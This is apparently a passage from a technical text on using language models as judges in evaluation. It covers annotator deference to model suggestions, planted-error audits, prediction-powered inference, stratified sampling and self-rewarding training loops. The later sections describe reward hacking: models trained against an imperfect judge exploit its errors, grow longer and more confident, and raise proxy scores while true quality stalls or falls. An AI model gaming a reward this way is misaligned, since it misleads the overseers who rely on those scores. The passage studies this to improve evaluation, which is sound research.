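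A ban on chatbots is hard to enforce when annotators work from home. The team can look for annotators whose labels match a popular chatbot's far more often than their colleagues' do, but a careful annotator will also often agree with a good model. The comparison is more informative on items the chatbot is known to get wrong, where a careful annotator has less reason to match it.

The judge can also influence human labels through a rubric it drafts. If the judge fails to detect invented citations, the rubric may not mention them. Annotators who follow it will then pass answers that contain them, and their agreement with the judge will look excellent.

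An earlier stage of Choi and colleagues' study, in which four experts drew up the list of topics, suggests how this happens. Two of them started from GPT-4's list of 22, mostly merged or deleted its entries, and ended up with 12. The two who worked without it ended up with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. Two pairs are too few to measure the effect, but the pair who had GPT-4's list added little of their own.

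In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) proposes that experts decide what matters before a model gives any help. In her prototype, an expert reads anonymised responses in random order and highlights or notes each important piece of information, called a nugget. A language model rewrites the note as a question, such as how demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico, and shows which responses it classifies as answering that question, but it can't add criteria of its own. The expert can then reword the question, and marks each nugget as something a response must have, should have or avoid.

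This seems the right order of work, though Dietz offers an argument and a prototype, not an experiment. The codebook revision described in the last section followed a similar order, since the experts labelled disputed remarks and gave their reasons before GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote anything. Dietz's prototype lets experts change the weights after seeing how the systems rank, which could make the test confirm what they already believed. A team could avoid this by fixing the weights using one set of responses and then scoring the systems on another.

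### What unaided annotators miss

Dietz also warns that annotators who work without help get tired, overlook details and change their standards as they go. A model can catch some of what they miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, annotators initially overlooked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, but a model recognised it.

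The classic evidence for model assistance comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which annotators looked for flaws in answers with or without model-written critiques. Those with critiques reported more flaws of every severity, including critical ones, although most of the increase was in minor flaws. They took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write down.

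A critique leaves annotators more room for judgement than a verdict does, because it points to a particular flaw they can check, but it still directs their attention. Most of the flaws that assisted annotators reported came from the model's critiques, and these flaws were about as numerous as all those found by unaided annotators. Assisted annotators must therefore have found fewer flaws by themselves than unaided annotators did. They also edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, and rated the answers lower than unaided annotators did. The lower ratings may have been more accurate, but the higher count of reported flaws alone does not prove it.

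More recent studies suggest that the value of assistance depends on how often the model is right. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people judge three mock criminal cases from witness statements, with verdicts from a fictitious AI system. The AI was right in the first two cases. Among people who saw its verdict before giving their own, 63% got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who gave their own first. In the third case the AI was wrong, and 37% of the people who saw its verdict first were right, compared with 66% of those who gave their own first.

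### Measuring how often annotators accept wrong suggestions

To find out how much its own annotators defer to the judge, a team can plant items on which it knows the suggestion is wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did this with 2,784 crowdworkers, who checked emissions figures from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them. Of the last seven figures each worker saw, four were wrong. Beck and colleagues define two rates:

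undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / wrong suggestions shown

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected / right suggestions shown

Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for what counts. A team that plants only obvious mistakes will therefore overestimate how many errors its annotators catch. The best planted items are real errors by the judge, such as those a specialist confirmed in an earlier blind audit. Annotators may learn to reject every suggestion unless the team also includes correct ones.

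A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Workers rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, when they were asked to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected. People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions, so undercorrection is worth calculating for each annotator. It is also worth tracking over time, in case annotators grow more trusting as they work. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) looked for this trend among students labelling posts and found that the students kept correcting many suggestions, so deference isn't inevitable.

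The rate at which annotators accept a model's wrong answers depends on whether it is calculated over all decisions or only those where the model was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with help from an image classifier. They report that students agreed with a wrong answer from the classifier in 15.6% of all decisions. The classifier was wrong on only 30% of the images, so the students accepted about 52% of its wrong answers. A more accurate classifier would have lowered the 15.6% figure even if the students had been just as trusting.

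Even the 52% overstates the classifier's influence, because a student may accept a wrong answer after making the same mistake independently. The students recorded a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's, and they changed a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times. So at most 59 of about 400 acceptances of wrong answers were changes of mind. Where nobody has recorded a first label, the team can give the same planted items to another group without suggestions:

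effect of suggestions = undercorrection − share of unaided annotators who choose the same wrong label

If annotators accept 20 of 50 planted wrong suggestions (40%) and unaided annotators make the same mistakes 15% of the time, the suggestions account for about 25 percentage points of the 40% error rate. The 40% figure alone has a margin of error of about 14 points, so 50 planted suggestions give only a rough estimate.

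If the scale has a middle option, the team should also count partial shifts toward the model's verdict. In a study by Agudo and colleagues, 150 participants saw the wrong verdict and could confirm or change it. Only 25 settled on that verdict, but another 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

These rates can also tell the team when a suggestion is worth showing. Let e be the judge's error rate on a group of items, u the undercorrection rate, o the overcorrection rate, and h the error rate of unaided annotators. When there are two possible labels, suggestions reduce errors if

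e × u + (1 − e) × o < h.

With u at 40%, o at 3% and h at 10%, suggestions help only if the judge is wrong on less than about 19% of the items. The judge in the last section was wrong on 45% of the 2,000 escalated pairs. If annotators saw its verdicts on those pairs, they would mislabel about 390, compared with 200 unaided. On the other 8,000 pairs, where the judge was wrong 13.75% of the time, suggestions would lower the annotators' error rate from 10% to about 8%. Both rates probably vary with difficulty, so this is only a rough guide. Escalation therefore selects the pairs on which showing the judge's verdict does the most harm. The formula applies only to training labels, because labels for auditing the judge must be independent of it even where its help would make them more accurate.

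### Designs compared

| Design | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label first, then see the suggestion | Labels that the suggestion changes, for better or worse | Mistakes that the annotator and the model both make |
| Two conflicting suggestions | Errors on which two models differ | Errors that both models make |
| Blind double labelling with adjudication | Slips by one annotator | Mistakes that both annotators make |
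| Planted wrong suggestions | How often annotators accept known errors | Kinds of error that nobody planted |

Having annotators label before they see the model's verdict, as in *WhoSaidIt*, takes little extra effort, but it keeps only the first label independent. In Agudo and colleagues' third case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, but only 43% gave the right final answer after seeing the AI's wrong verdict. A team should therefore store both labels and use the first to audit the model judge. For training, it can send the changed labels to a specialist, because some of the changes will be real corrections.

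Whether those changes are improvements depends on which labels are treated as correct. Baltay and colleagues first scored the students against labels from the public X-ray collection that had also supplied the classifier's training data. By those labels, seeing the classifier's answer changed 184 diagnoses from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the original labels or the classifier's answers. On the 27 images that the panel could classify clearly, the counts were 61 and 40, respectively.

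The difference came mostly from the other 23 images, which the panel found too ambiguous to judge. Measured against the original labels, the classifier's help on those images led to 116 corrections and only 26 new errors. It appeared most helpful where the right answer was most doubtful, and agreeing with it there may have meant little more than agreeing with the source of its training labels. The panel isn't a perfect standard either, as its members' independent grades had a kappa of only 0.18.

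*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) shows annotators two conflicting suggestions. Two models from different companies transcribe entries in old French medical directories. If the models agree, the software accepts the entry. If they differ, a person looks at the page and both versions. A second pair of models and another person repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles any remaining differences. On a test page with about 380 fields, the final word error rate was 0.3%.

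Yi argues that a conflict between the models reduces anchoring because there is no single answer to accept. This is plausible, but the error rates are for the whole system, so they can't isolate that effect. If both models are wrong in different ways, the person may still choose between two wrong answers. Entries on which the models agree reach a person only through random checks, which Yi includes because models can share errors. The design works well for response pairs with only two possible labels, because telling a specialist that one grader chose A and another chose B favours neither answer, as long as the specialist doesn't know which grader was the judge.

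Blind double labelling gives the strongest reference but is also the most expensive design. Yi used it for the test page, which two people transcribed without any model's help before reconciling their versions. If two annotators each err independently on 10% of the 300 audit pairs, they will disagree on about 54 and make the same mistake on about three. With a specialist settling the disagreements, the audit would take about 654 labels instead of 300. The team could double-label 100 of the pairs to check how reliable its annotators are, and hide the judge's verdicts on all 300 at no extra cost.

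## Measuring quality with few human labels

The team in the running example set aside 500 human labels to measure the successor, and its judge has scored all 10,000 of the successor's answers at almost no cost. The judge's average is precise but biased. The average of the human labels avoids that bias but is less precise because there are only 500 of them. Several methods combine the two, and they still need human labels, but fewer than human labelling alone would need for the same precision.

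### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average over a large number of outputs and corrects it with a small random sample that people have labelled too. Let s be the human label for an output (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and j the judge's label. If people label n outputs and the judge alone scores another N, then

PPI estimate = average of j over the N outputs + average of (s − j) over the n outputs.

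The second average estimates how far the judge is from people. Adding it cancels the judge's bias on average, however large the bias is. The variance of the estimate is

Var(j)/N + Var(s − j)/n.

When N is very large, the first term is close to zero, and the variance depends almost entirely on how much the judge's errors vary. Using the human labels alone would give a variance of Var(s)/n, so PPI helps only if the judge's errors vary less than the human labels do.

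A judge can agree with people most of the time and still fail that condition. In the earlier test of 300 responses, people passed 90%, the judge passed 83%, and the two agreed on 89%. Suppose the judge passes 81% of a much larger set without human labels. PPI adds the seven-point difference and gives 88%. The human labels have a variance of 0.090 and the judge's errors 0.105, so the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 1.9 points with PPI and 1.7 from the human labels alone.

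The remedy is to apply only part of the correction. The tuned form of PPI is

tuned estimate = average of s over the n outputs + λ × (average of j over the N outputs − average of j over the n outputs).

Setting λ to 0 gives the human average, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The reasoning is that if the judge passes more of the labelled sample than of the rest, the sample was probably a little easier than the rest, and the human average should come down. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two judge averages are equal in expectation. With plentiful judge scores, the variance is

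[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, j) + λ² Var(j)] / n,

which is lowest when λ = Cov(s, j)/Var(j). Substituting that value gives

Var(s) × (1 − ρ²)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's. A team without a judge would therefore need 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels for the same precision. In the example, λ is about 0.45 and ρ about 0.56, so the saving factor is 1.45. The estimate becomes 89.1% with a standard error of 1.4 points, and the 300 labels are worth about 436.

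More judge scores cannot raise this factor. Dorner and colleagues prove that when human and judge labels are both binary, no other unbiased method that uses the same scores has a lower variance. The factor depends on the judge's correlation with people rather than how often it agrees with them. In the example, a judge that marked one response in ten as a failure at random would agree with people on 82% of responses and have no bias, but its correlation with them would be zero and it would save no human labels. GPT-5.2 comes close to this in the comparisons involving GPT-4-1106-Preview, where its correlation of 0.18 with LMArena visitors gives a factor of 1.03. With its scores, 1,000 votes would give about the same precision as 1,033 votes alone.

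### The twofold limit

The saving is limited when the model under test is at least as good as its judge. Dorner and colleagues assume a binary judge whose rate of agreement with people is at least 50%, but no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are good. They prove that ρ² is then at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The assumption suits newly released models, which may be better at a task than any model available to judge them.

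An example shows where the limit comes from. If 900 of a model's 1,000 answers are good, the model is wrong on 100, and we assume the judge is also wrong on 100. If the judge flags all 100 bad answers, its 100 errors are all false flags, so half of its 200 flags are false. If it misses 40 bad answers, its other 60 errors are false flags, and half of its 120 flags are still false. ρ² is highest when the judge catches every bad answer, at 0.44, which gives a saving factor of 1.8. The factor approaches two as bad answers become rarer.

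The saving can be much smaller. On questions with two possible answers, the factor is at most 1.125 if the model gets right everything the judge gets right. This was true in the earlier example, where a judge that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly ranked two better models in the wrong order. Human labels could correct that ranking, but the factor is about 1.01 for both models, so the judge's scores would hardly reduce the number of labels needed.

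Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for existing benchmark results. On MMLU, they graded each model using another model's answers as the key. The factor was below two, and often well below, except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced the experts who compared responses, the factor approached two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it stayed below two even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest. These are best-case figures because they assume unlimited judge scores and the ideal λ.

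A judge that gives probabilities can do better than one that only gives a pass or fail. On MMLU, the researchers used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer instead of only the answer it chose. For every model they tested, this raised the factor by which the judge reduces the number of labels needed. The factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, but slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge. For tuned PPI, they also prove a more general limit of 2/ε on this factor, where the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model. A judge with half the model's error rate could save up to three quarters of the labels.

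The limit therefore matters less where judging is much easier than doing the task, which may be true when the judge can check a claim against its source. The same mathematics applies to crowdworkers who stand in for specialists. If the crowdworkers are wrong more often than the model, their labels can at most halve the number of specialist labels needed.

In the running example, narrowing the margin of error from 4.4 points to 2 would take about 2,400 human labels. Using a model as a judge could reduce that to about 1,200 at best, because of the twofold limit.

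### Using the scores to draw the sample

The team can also use the judge's scores before anyone labels anything. It sorts the answers into strata (groups with similar scores) and draws a random sample from each. Suppose it wants to know what share of the successor's 10,000 answers people would pass, and the scores produce these strata.

| Judge's score | Answers | Human pass rate | Labels in proportion to size | Labels concentrated in the middle |
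|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 20% | 100 | 50 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 50% | 150 | 400 |
| High | 5,000 | 90% | 250 | 50 |

The true pass rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 64%. A simple random sample of 500 has a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/500), or 2.1 points. Part of that error comes from the luck of the draw, since the sample might contain 120 low-scoring answers instead of 100. Proportional stratified sampling removes this part by fixing the number of labels from each stratum. If W is a stratum's share of the answers, p its pass rate and n its number of labels, the variance of the weighted average is

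Σ W² p(1 − p)/n.

The standard error falls to 1.7 points, and the 500 labels do the work of about 758 random ones.

Now suppose the team reuses labels it collected for training, most of them from the middle stratum, where the judge was least sure. The last column of the table shows the split. The raw average of these labels is 51%, which is 13 points too low. Weighting each stratum by its true size brings the expected result back to 64%, but the standard error is 2.5 points, larger than for a simple random sample. About 71% of the variance comes from the high-scoring stratum, which contains half the answers but has only 50 labels. Labels chosen for training therefore tend to give poor estimates even after reweighting. Reweighting does remove the bias in this example, because the draw within each stratum was random.

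The best split, known as Neyman allocation, puts more labels in strata that are large and whose human labels vary. It makes the number of labels in each stratum proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)). Here that means about 105, 197 and 198 labels, which lowers the standard error only from 1.74 points to 1.70. The team would also need to know in advance the pass rates it is trying to estimate.

Stratification and PPI remove much of the same error. If the judge's score for each answer were simply the pass rate of its stratum (0.2, 0.5 or 0.9), ρ² would be 0.34 and tuned PPI would have a saving factor of 1.52, the same as proportional stratification. Combining the two would save no more labels than using either alone, because the score would be constant within each stratum and leave no differences to correct. Real scores do vary within a stratum, so experiments are needed to measure how much PPI adds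 to stratification.

### What correction adds after stratification

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared these methods on four datasets that already had human labels.

| Dataset | Items | What people judged | Source of the automatic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 pairs | Which response was better | Mistral and Qwen judges |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 pairs | Whether a GPT-4 model beat its opponent | Mistral and Qwen judges |
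| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 pairs | Which response was better | Mistral and Qwen judges |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supported the answer | AutoAIS, an automatic check |

On the Arena data they also estimated how much better GPT-4 models did against Claude models than against GPT-3.5 models. With two judges for each target, this made eight tests on preference data, in addition to the 19 on AttributedQA.

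The software hid the human labels, revealed only those that a method selected, and compared the method's estimate with the true figure, the average of all the labels. It repeated each test thousands of times and measured the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the estimate and the true figure. Lowering the MSE by 10% saves roughly 10% of the labels. In the main tests, the methods could select a quarter of the labels, a much larger share than most teams could afford.

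Stratifying by score reduced the MSE in every case. Without score strata, the MSE was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data than with ten strata, and nearly three times as high for one AttributedQA system. Datasets with natural groups, such as types of task, had ten strata in each group. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the items, the gain disappeared, so it must have come from the information in the scores.

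Correcting the stratified estimate added little. Liu and colleagues used the complete human labels to find the best λ for each stratum, and even those values lowered the MSE by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. In practice, a team has to estimate λ from the labels it has bought, which adds error. The most stable version that the researchers highlight changed the MSE by between −2.5% and +0.5%. Estimating a separate λ for each stratum without any restraint raised the MSE by 3% to 9% on the preference data.

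Correction did much better without score strata, lowering the MSE by 5% to 38% on the preference data, so it works better as an alternative to stratification than as an addition. A team that has already labelled a simple random sample can still benefit from correction. A team that has yet to buy its labels can stratify by score and take a weighted average of the human labels, which is the starting procedure Liu and colleagues recommend.

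The suggested number of strata is five to ten, or fewer when labels are scarce. HelpSteer3 has four natural groups, so dividing each into ten strata makes 40 in total. With 100 labels, 30 of those strata get only two labels each, and using five strata per group instead of ten gave a lower error.

### Giving some strata more labels

Proportional sampling assigns some labels to strata where people nearly always give the same verdict. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that used the judge's probabilities to predict how much the human labels would vary in each stratum, and assigned more labels where it predicted more variation. The rule lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. On the preference data, they ranged from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase. The 7% reduction, on HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, shrank to under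 3% when the budget fell from a quarter of the labels to 5%.

The two extreme cases show that the rule works best when human verdicts vary little in the strata that lose labels. For the system with the largest gain, people gave the same verdict on every answer in the five lowest strata, so it made sense to move labels elsewhere. For the system with the largest loss, AutoAIS scored every answer in the top stratum as almost certainly supported by the evidence, and the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five. But people found only 77% of those answers supported.

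Making the automatic scores less confident before applying the rule reduced the MSE in 20 of the 27 tests, while making them more confident raised it in 26. This fits the overconfidence described in earlier sections, but less extreme probabilities also help by moving the allocation closer to proportional.

A team can use part of its labelling budget on a pilot to see where the human labels vary, instead of trusting the judge's confidence. In the main tests, the pilot used about a fifth of the labels, and the researchers then averaged the pilot and later labels together in each stratum. For all 19 systems on AttributedQA, allocation based on the pilot alone did worse than allocation based on the judge's scores. An allocation halfway between the two did better than the scores alone for 17 systems, with a median reduction in MSE of 7.4%. The same compromise helped in only one of the eight tests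 on preference data, so a team can't assume that a pilot will improve on the scores alone.

A pilot also introduces a bias when the team uses its results to decide how many more labels to collect. Suppose the true pass rate in a stratum is 90% and the team labels five answers. If all five pass, the team assumes the stratum hardly varies and labels only one more. If any fail, it labels another 20. A pilot with no failures then supplies five of the six labels in the final average, while a pilot with any failures supplies only five of 25. As a result, the estimate would average 93.7% instead of 90%. In the AttributedQA tests, this kind of bias reached 1.83 points.

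### Intervals that are too narrow

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true figure in 95% of repeated samples. After a pilot, the usual intervals often contained it less than 95% of the time. The table gives results for the 19 AttributedQA systems at 250 labels each.

| How the team allocates labels | Median MSE relative to the scores alone | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| By the automatic scores | 1.00 | 93.8% to 95.1% |
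| By the pilot | 1.10 | 75.2% to 91.2% |
| Halfway between the two | 0.93 | 88.1% to 93.5% |

The compromise had the lowest error, but its intervals missed the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows. Such an interval would have the same problem if the team used it to report the successor's pass rate.

Coverage was still only 85.0% to 93.0% when Liu and colleagues removed the bias by combining the pilot and later labels so that both the estimate and its estimated variance were unbiased. The estimated variance was right on average because a few large overestimates offset many underestimates. In 27% to 46% of runs, depending on the system, it was less than half the true variance. When the researchers replaced the estimated variance with a fixed value calculated from the complete labels, coverage rose to between 94.0% and 95.2%.

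Very small samples cause this. If people pass 90% of the answers in a stratum and the team labels two of them, there is an 82% chance that both labels match. The estimated variance for that stratum is then zero, as though the team knew its pass rate exactly. This can also happen without a pilot. For one AttributedQA system with 100 labels, allocation by the automatic scores gave 85.5% coverage.

A team can test its intervals in advance on an older dataset that people have fully labelled. It hides the labels, runs the planned procedure a few thousand times, and counts how often the interval contains the true average. If that happens too rarely, the team can merge small strata or give them more labels, then repeat the test.

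### Active statistical inference

Strata treat all answers with similar scores alike. Active statistical inference, which Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2024, instead gives every answer its own probability of going to a person. The probability is higher where the judge is less certain. If π is that probability, the basic estimate is the average over all answers of

j + (s − j)/π for an answer that a person labelled, and j for any other.

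Dividing by π compensates for the uneven sampling, much as the weights in Kossen and colleagues' active testing do. An answer with a 2% chance of selection represents 50 answers like it, so its correction counts 50 times.

Confident errors are again the danger. Suppose the judge gives a bad answer a score of 0.98 and the method gives it a 1% chance of selection. If it is selected, its correction lowers the estimate for 10,000 answers by nearly one percentage point. Most samples will miss this answer, and in the few that include it, the correction will be too large. A later version, RobustASI, uses a pilot to decide how far to move the selection probabilities back towards equal.

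Liu and colleagues tested both versions at a nominal 250 labels per AttributedQA system. RobustASI had a lower MSE than the same procedure with equal probabilities for 18 of the 19 systems, but it did better than proportional stratified sampling for only four. The original method did better than stratified sampling for seven. On the preference data, RobustASI was worse than stratified sampling in all eight tests. Stratification could achieve most of active selection's improvement over a plain random sample, without a pilot or a model of the judge's errors.

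RobustASI controls only the expected number of labels, and it went over 250 in about 48% of runs. The excess was small on average, but it matters to a team whose annotation contract has a fixed limit. The original method, as the researchers ran it, stops at the limit and used about 245 labels.

### When better estimates give a worse ranking

Teams often care more about which model is best than about a model's exact pass rate. Liu and colleagues ranked the 19 AttributedQA systems with 250 labels each and checked the result against the ranking from all the labels.

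| How the team allocates labels | Pairs of systems in the wrong order | Best system identified | Share of the top three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to stratum size | 6.68% | 99.07% | 96.16% |
| By the automatic scores | 6.85% | 97.21% | 94.49% |
| Halfway between scores and pilot | 5.99% | 99.40% | 95.86% |

Allocating labels by the scores lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems but made the ranking worse on all three measures. The difference was larger with fewer labels. With 100 labels per system, the wrong system came first in 14.2% of runs, compared with 10.1% under proportional sampling.

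One reason is that the average does not show which systems lost precision. The rule did badly on the two systems that re-ranked their search results. One of these was the true winner, with 71.4% of its answers supported, and the MSE for that system rose by 51%. Smaller errors on systems in the middle of the table could not make up for a larger one at the top, where the runner-up was six points behind.

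Another reason is that a ranking depends on differences. For two systems A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If people label both systems' answers to the same questions, a hard set of questions lowers both scores, and part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If each score has a standard error of 2.1 points, the difference has a standard error of 3.0 points when the errors are independent, but 2.1 when their correlation is 0.5. In the tests, proportional sampling identified the best system 99.07% of the time when the systems shared one ordering of the questions, and 98.04% when each had its own. Allocating labels by the scores reduced the covariance between systems, and that reduction accounted for about 80% of the increase in the variance of the average difference. For the winner and its two closest rivals, though, the larger errors on individual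 systems mattered more than the reduced covariance.

The team in the running example should therefore have people label the successor's and the deployed model's answers to the same prompts. If it also uses PPI, it should choose λ to suit estimating the difference between the two models' scores, because the values that are best for each model separately may not be best for comparing them. Dorner and colleagues warn that, with more than two models, each comparison then uses different estimates of the same model's score, so the rankings may be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

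### Choosing which models to compare next

A public leaderboard can use the votes so far to decide which two models to show visitors next, but the ranking can still be very uncertain. In an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the data were compatible with the top model ranking anywhere from first to 29th.

Concentrating votes on the closest contests makes better use of them, but it can distort the ranking. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each model a single strength, while real preferences depend on the prompt. When no single set of strengths can match every win rate, the fitted strengths match the pairs with the most votes more closely. A change in how the site picks pairs can therefore change the ranking even if nobody's preferences change.

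*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes PP-Rank, a method that corrects for a site showing some pairs of models more often than others. It divides each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair. If the site shows one pair 2% of the time and another 20%, a vote on the rarer pair counts ten times as much. PP-Rank then adds a judge's predictions on prompts without votes, corrects them with the weighted votes, as PPI does, and tunes how much the predictions count. Every pair must keep some minimum chance of selection, because otherwise the weights could grow without limit.

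The researchers tested it on responses from ten models, using the average of ten judges' scores as the prediction. Each trial had 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts without votes. In 38% of trials, the votes alone were enough to establish which model was best when the software chose pairs at random. Choosing pairs that involved the remaining contenders raised this to 52%, and adding the judges' predictions raised it to 74%.

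In a separate test with a simpler selection rule, the predictions reduced the mean squared error of the models' estimated strengths by 36%, about as much as collecting 1.6 times as many votes would. The estimated order of all ten models was still exactly right in only 36% of trials with the predictions, compared with 29% without them.

Standard tuned PPI, which doesn't account for how the site chose the pairs, did badly here. Sargent and colleagues checked 90% confidence intervals for the difference in strength between each of the 45 pairs of models. With standard tuned PPI, the least reliable interval never contained the true difference under a rule that mostly showed the current top five, and contained it 17% of the time under a rule modelled on Arena's in 2025. With PP-Rank, the least reliable interval contained the true difference 88% of the time under both rules.

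The size of the benefit from the judges is less certain, because the "human" preferences in these trials came from a Skywork reward model. It always chose the response it scored higher, unless the two scores were close enough for a tie. Real visitors are less consistent, and a group of language models may predict a reward model's choices better than a person's. If the correlation were as low as GPT-5.2's 0.18, the predictions would add very little.

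Human votes are still necessary when the judge is good. Sargent and colleagues prove that if people's preferences between two models are partly random, a site that lets the chance of showing that pair fall to zero can't estimate the pair's win rate with the usual precision. In simulations with four models, a judge that gave the true probability of every preference let the site show expensive models less often and cut its costs by 53% without losing precision. A judge halfway between that one and an uninformative one cut costs by 14%.

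## Repeated rounds in which a model grades its own training data

Suppose the team in the running example is satisfied with the new model and repeats the process for three more rounds. Each time, the same judge picks the pairs that people see, labels the other 8,000, and evaluates whether the new model has improved. If the judge wrongly favours answers that sound certain, training on its labels makes the next model sound more certain, and the judge then gives that model a higher score. Few of these pairs go to annotators, because the judge's confidence scores for those verdicts are high. The error therefore affects the training data, the model and the reported results, whereas in a single evaluation it would have produced only one wrong number.

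Repeated rounds can go wrong in three ways. Training can exploit the judge's errors, so that the judge's scores rise while quality as rated by people stalls or falls. Training on model output can make the data less varied. A failure that the judge misses may never reach an annotator, so nobody corrects it. All three can happen even if the judge doesn't favor its own outputs or those of related models, though such a preference would make them worse.

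### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, took people out of the loop almost entirely. They trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of answering requests and 1,630 examples of judging answers, which they had checked against human rankings. After that, each round had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
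2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5, three times over, and the software averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO.

| | Human examples only | After one self-graded round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
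| Agreement with human rankings when judging pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of an answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy on science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new human labels. But its answers more than doubled in length, and a judge may reward length for its own sake. On the five benchmarks with definite answers, four scores fell by 1.7 to 4.4 points between the first column and the last, and the fifth didn't change. Yuan and colleagues also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found the same trend as GPT-4 did. This agreement is reassuring, but the sample was small and the judges had built the system.

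Longer responses can't explain all of the improvement. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method on Llama 3 8B with a control on length. Over four rounds, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 35.5%, while the average length rose only from 1,899 to 2,005. The fourth round added 0.6 points to the win rate. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-adjusted win rate of a similar self-judging model fell from 21.8% after the second round to 16.9% after the third. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts every round may have caused the drop.

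In a later, more encouraging result, *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of images and text on its own output for four rounds. The judge improved by about 10% in the first round and about 3% in each of the others, so a few rounds of self-grading can help, and most of the benefit seems to come early. However, all the win rates above come from model judges, whose scores become unreliable in this kind of training.

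### When the score rises and the quality does not

The classic experiment on this problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), predates self-rewarding training. The researchers set out to measure how true quality changes as a model trains against an imperfect reward model. Human evaluation would have required too many labels, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those. They then optimized a language model's outputs against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which they did not use in the optimization.

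They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n, the language model writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The constant α describes the early gain in gold reward, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. The proxy reward keeps rising past the peak, so it doesn't show where the peak is.

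Random errors in the proxy would not be enough to make the gold reward fall. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high score would still select for quality. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of quality on average. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so the proxy's errors must have been more harmful than this kind of noise.

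More labels raised the peak and reduced the later damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The 2,000 escalated pairs in the running example would therefore be a poor basis for training a reward model from scratch, although a team today would probably start from one already trained on other preference data. Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

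A gold model can itself be wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, instead used school maths problems with known answers. Wang trained two small Qwen models by reinforcement learning on the verdicts of a fixed judge, which saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. The table shows the larger model (1.5 billion parameters) before and after 150 training steps.

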